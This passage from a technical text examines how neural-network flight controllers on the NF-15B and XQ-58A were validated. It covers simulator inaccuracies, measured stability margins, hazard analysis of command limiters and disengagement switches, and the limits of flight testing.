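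A setting chosen in simulation to keep the network from learning too much also kept it from correcting a real problem. The aerodynamic model was not obviously at fault, since a linear model with the weights recorded in flight reproduced the unusual roll response. The simulated manoeuvres had not captured how this pilot would fly this task, or which weights the network would learn as a result. Flight tests can reveal unrealistic test conditions in simulation as well as unmodelled physics.

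### Where the F-15 differed from its simulator

The NF-15B simulator was very accurate in some respects. Larson and colleagues recorded a pilot's control movements during a flight with a frozen stabilator and fed them into the simulation. The aircraft's simulated angles and rotation rates closely matched those from the flight, as did the network's outputs, apart from a very small yaw signal. This is little evidence that the Skyhunter's simulator was also accurate, because NASA's simulator was a high-fidelity model of an aircraft with years of test flights behind it, while the Skyhunter's aerodynamic constants began as estimates from design software.

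But the canard failure was milder in flight than the simulator had predicted. At a factor of −0.5, the aircraft flew so well without the network that the network could improve little, and the team planned larger failures for later flights. With the stabilator frozen at trim, the damping ratio of the aircraft's fast pitching motion was 0.43 in flight. Simulated tests gave 0.50 and 0.52 with the two pilots flying and 0.72 with automated inputs, so the simulator overstated how quickly the motion dies away. A formula that predicts pilots' ratings from such measurements gave between 6.5 and 7.7 on the simulated data for this failure, while the pilots' actual ratings without the network ranged from 3 to 6.

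Some gaps in the models matter mainly after a failure. Bomben and colleagues warn that the usual standards for aircraft simulation don't cover how pitch control surfaces also affect roll and yaw. This coupling is minor when the surfaces on both sides of the aircraft move together, but it becomes important when one side jams and the other has to compensate. A simulator that matches ordinary flights can therefore be least accurate in the situations a backup is meant to handle.

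The project also had to trade performance against stability margin. An early controller had very high gains and handled simulated failures so well that the network added little, but these gains risked exciting vibrations in the aircraft's structure. When the engineers lowered them, the controller handled failures less well and depended more on the network. The high gains would have looked better in a simulation that treated the aircraft as perfectly rigid.

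### Stability margins measured in flight

In later flights, NASA increased the canard failure and measured the stability margins that the Kansas tests lacked. The pilot moved the stick back and forth at a steadily rising frequency. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* calculates the margins by combining the aircraft's measured response with a model of the control system. The table converts his gain margins from decibels into the percentage by which the loop's strength could fall before the aircraft became unstable.

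| Canard factor | Tolerated loss of strength, network off | Phase margin, network off | Tolerated loss of strength, network on | Phase margin, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 47° | 52% | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 41° | 53% | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 28° | 41% | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 17° | 44% | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | 12° | Not flown | Not flown |

Without the network, the stability margins shrank steadily as the failure grew, and at −1.75 the aircraft was barely stable. With the network on, the margins changed much less. This is the clearest benefit in the NF-15B results, and it doesn't depend on a pilot's opinion.

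The calculation treats the network's weights as constant, but they kept changing. When the pilot repeated the frequency test at a factor of −1.5, the weights moved further and one reached its limit. The loop became stronger, which brought the aircraft's response closer to the target but reduced its margin at high frequencies. Bosworth saw signs of a resonance developing at about 15 radians per second and warned that continued learning could eventually excite the aircraft's structure.

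The learning rule responded to errors and did not measure stability margin, so it would begin to correct for a lost margin only when the aircraft started to oscillate. Learning from the real aircraft removes the modelling error, but it can still gradually reduce the margins, as training in a simulator can.

### A hazard analysis before the XQ-58A flights

In July 2023, the US Air Force flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet, under the control of neural networks trained by deep reinforcement learning in simulation. The networks commanded roll rate, throttle and acceleration perpendicular to the wings. In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas describe the hazard analysis that preceded the flight. In STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts list the ways a command could cause harm, such as by coming too late, lasting too long or not coming at all,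 and then work out what could lead to each.

Limiters clipped each network command to a permitted range, and an automatic mechanism disabled the network if the aircraft crossed a speed or altitude limit. The network was also trained to stay within limits and had software to disable itself. A remote pilot could switch it off at any time. In their analysis, Bowers and Thomas treated the network as a black box that might do anything at any moment, which is also the premise of the Simplex architecture.

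They found that the limiters could miss dangerous commands because each one checked the size of a command but not whether two acceptable commands would be unsafe together. The limiters also kept no record of earlier commands, so the network could have driven the aircraft into growing oscillations without exceeding the permitted range. The NF-15B's floating limiter does track how a command changes over time, but it can also miss oscillations small enough to fit inside its window. Both safeguards work best against sudden, sustained faults, whereas a controller with too little stability margin typically fails by oscillating.

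Another finding was that the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the network was doing. The display showed when the aircraft was in "autonomy mode", but the network wasn't always in control in that mode. A human backup needs to know which controller is flying before deciding whether to take over.

A more basic problem was that the team couldn't test the automatic disabling mechanism in flight without approaching the real speed and altitude limits, because the mechanism's settings were hard to change. Bowers and Thomas judged the overall protection "effective but imperfect" and concluded that the aircraft's own mechanisms would not prevent every likely problem. The design was already fixed, and extra test procedures could cover some of the gaps but tended to be heavy-handed. The analysis identifies what might go wrong but does not report how often the safeguards acted in the July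 flights.

### Why flights rarely test the switch

Flight crews try to avoid states where a safety switch would have to save the aircraft. The NF-15B pilots flew formation at a wider spacing than normal in case the system disconnected unexpectedly. The team also ruled out freezing the stabilator more than 4 degrees from trim, because a sudden return to the conventional controller could have disturbed the aircraft too much. These precautions were sensible, but they left the safeguards untested in some of the most severe conditions. Small quadrotors are cheaper to crash, so a team can accept more failures, such as the two failures in ten flights through the moving gap.

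Flight hours are also scarce. The Kansas network flew for 69 minutes without losing control of the aircraft, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of such losses is about 2.6 per hour. The flights showed that the network could handle real gusts, sensors and servos. They were far too short to show that dangerous commands are rare, and the switch never clearly stopped one during them.

Engineers can test some safety limits in flight without putting the aircraft in real danger. Bowers and Thomas recommend making the limits adjustable. A crew could then set an artificial altitude floor well above the real one and have the network descend through it. This would show whether the safety mechanism detects the violation, how long it takes to act and how much height the aircraft loses before it recovers. If the mechanism failed, the crew would still have the distance between the two floors in which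 to take over.
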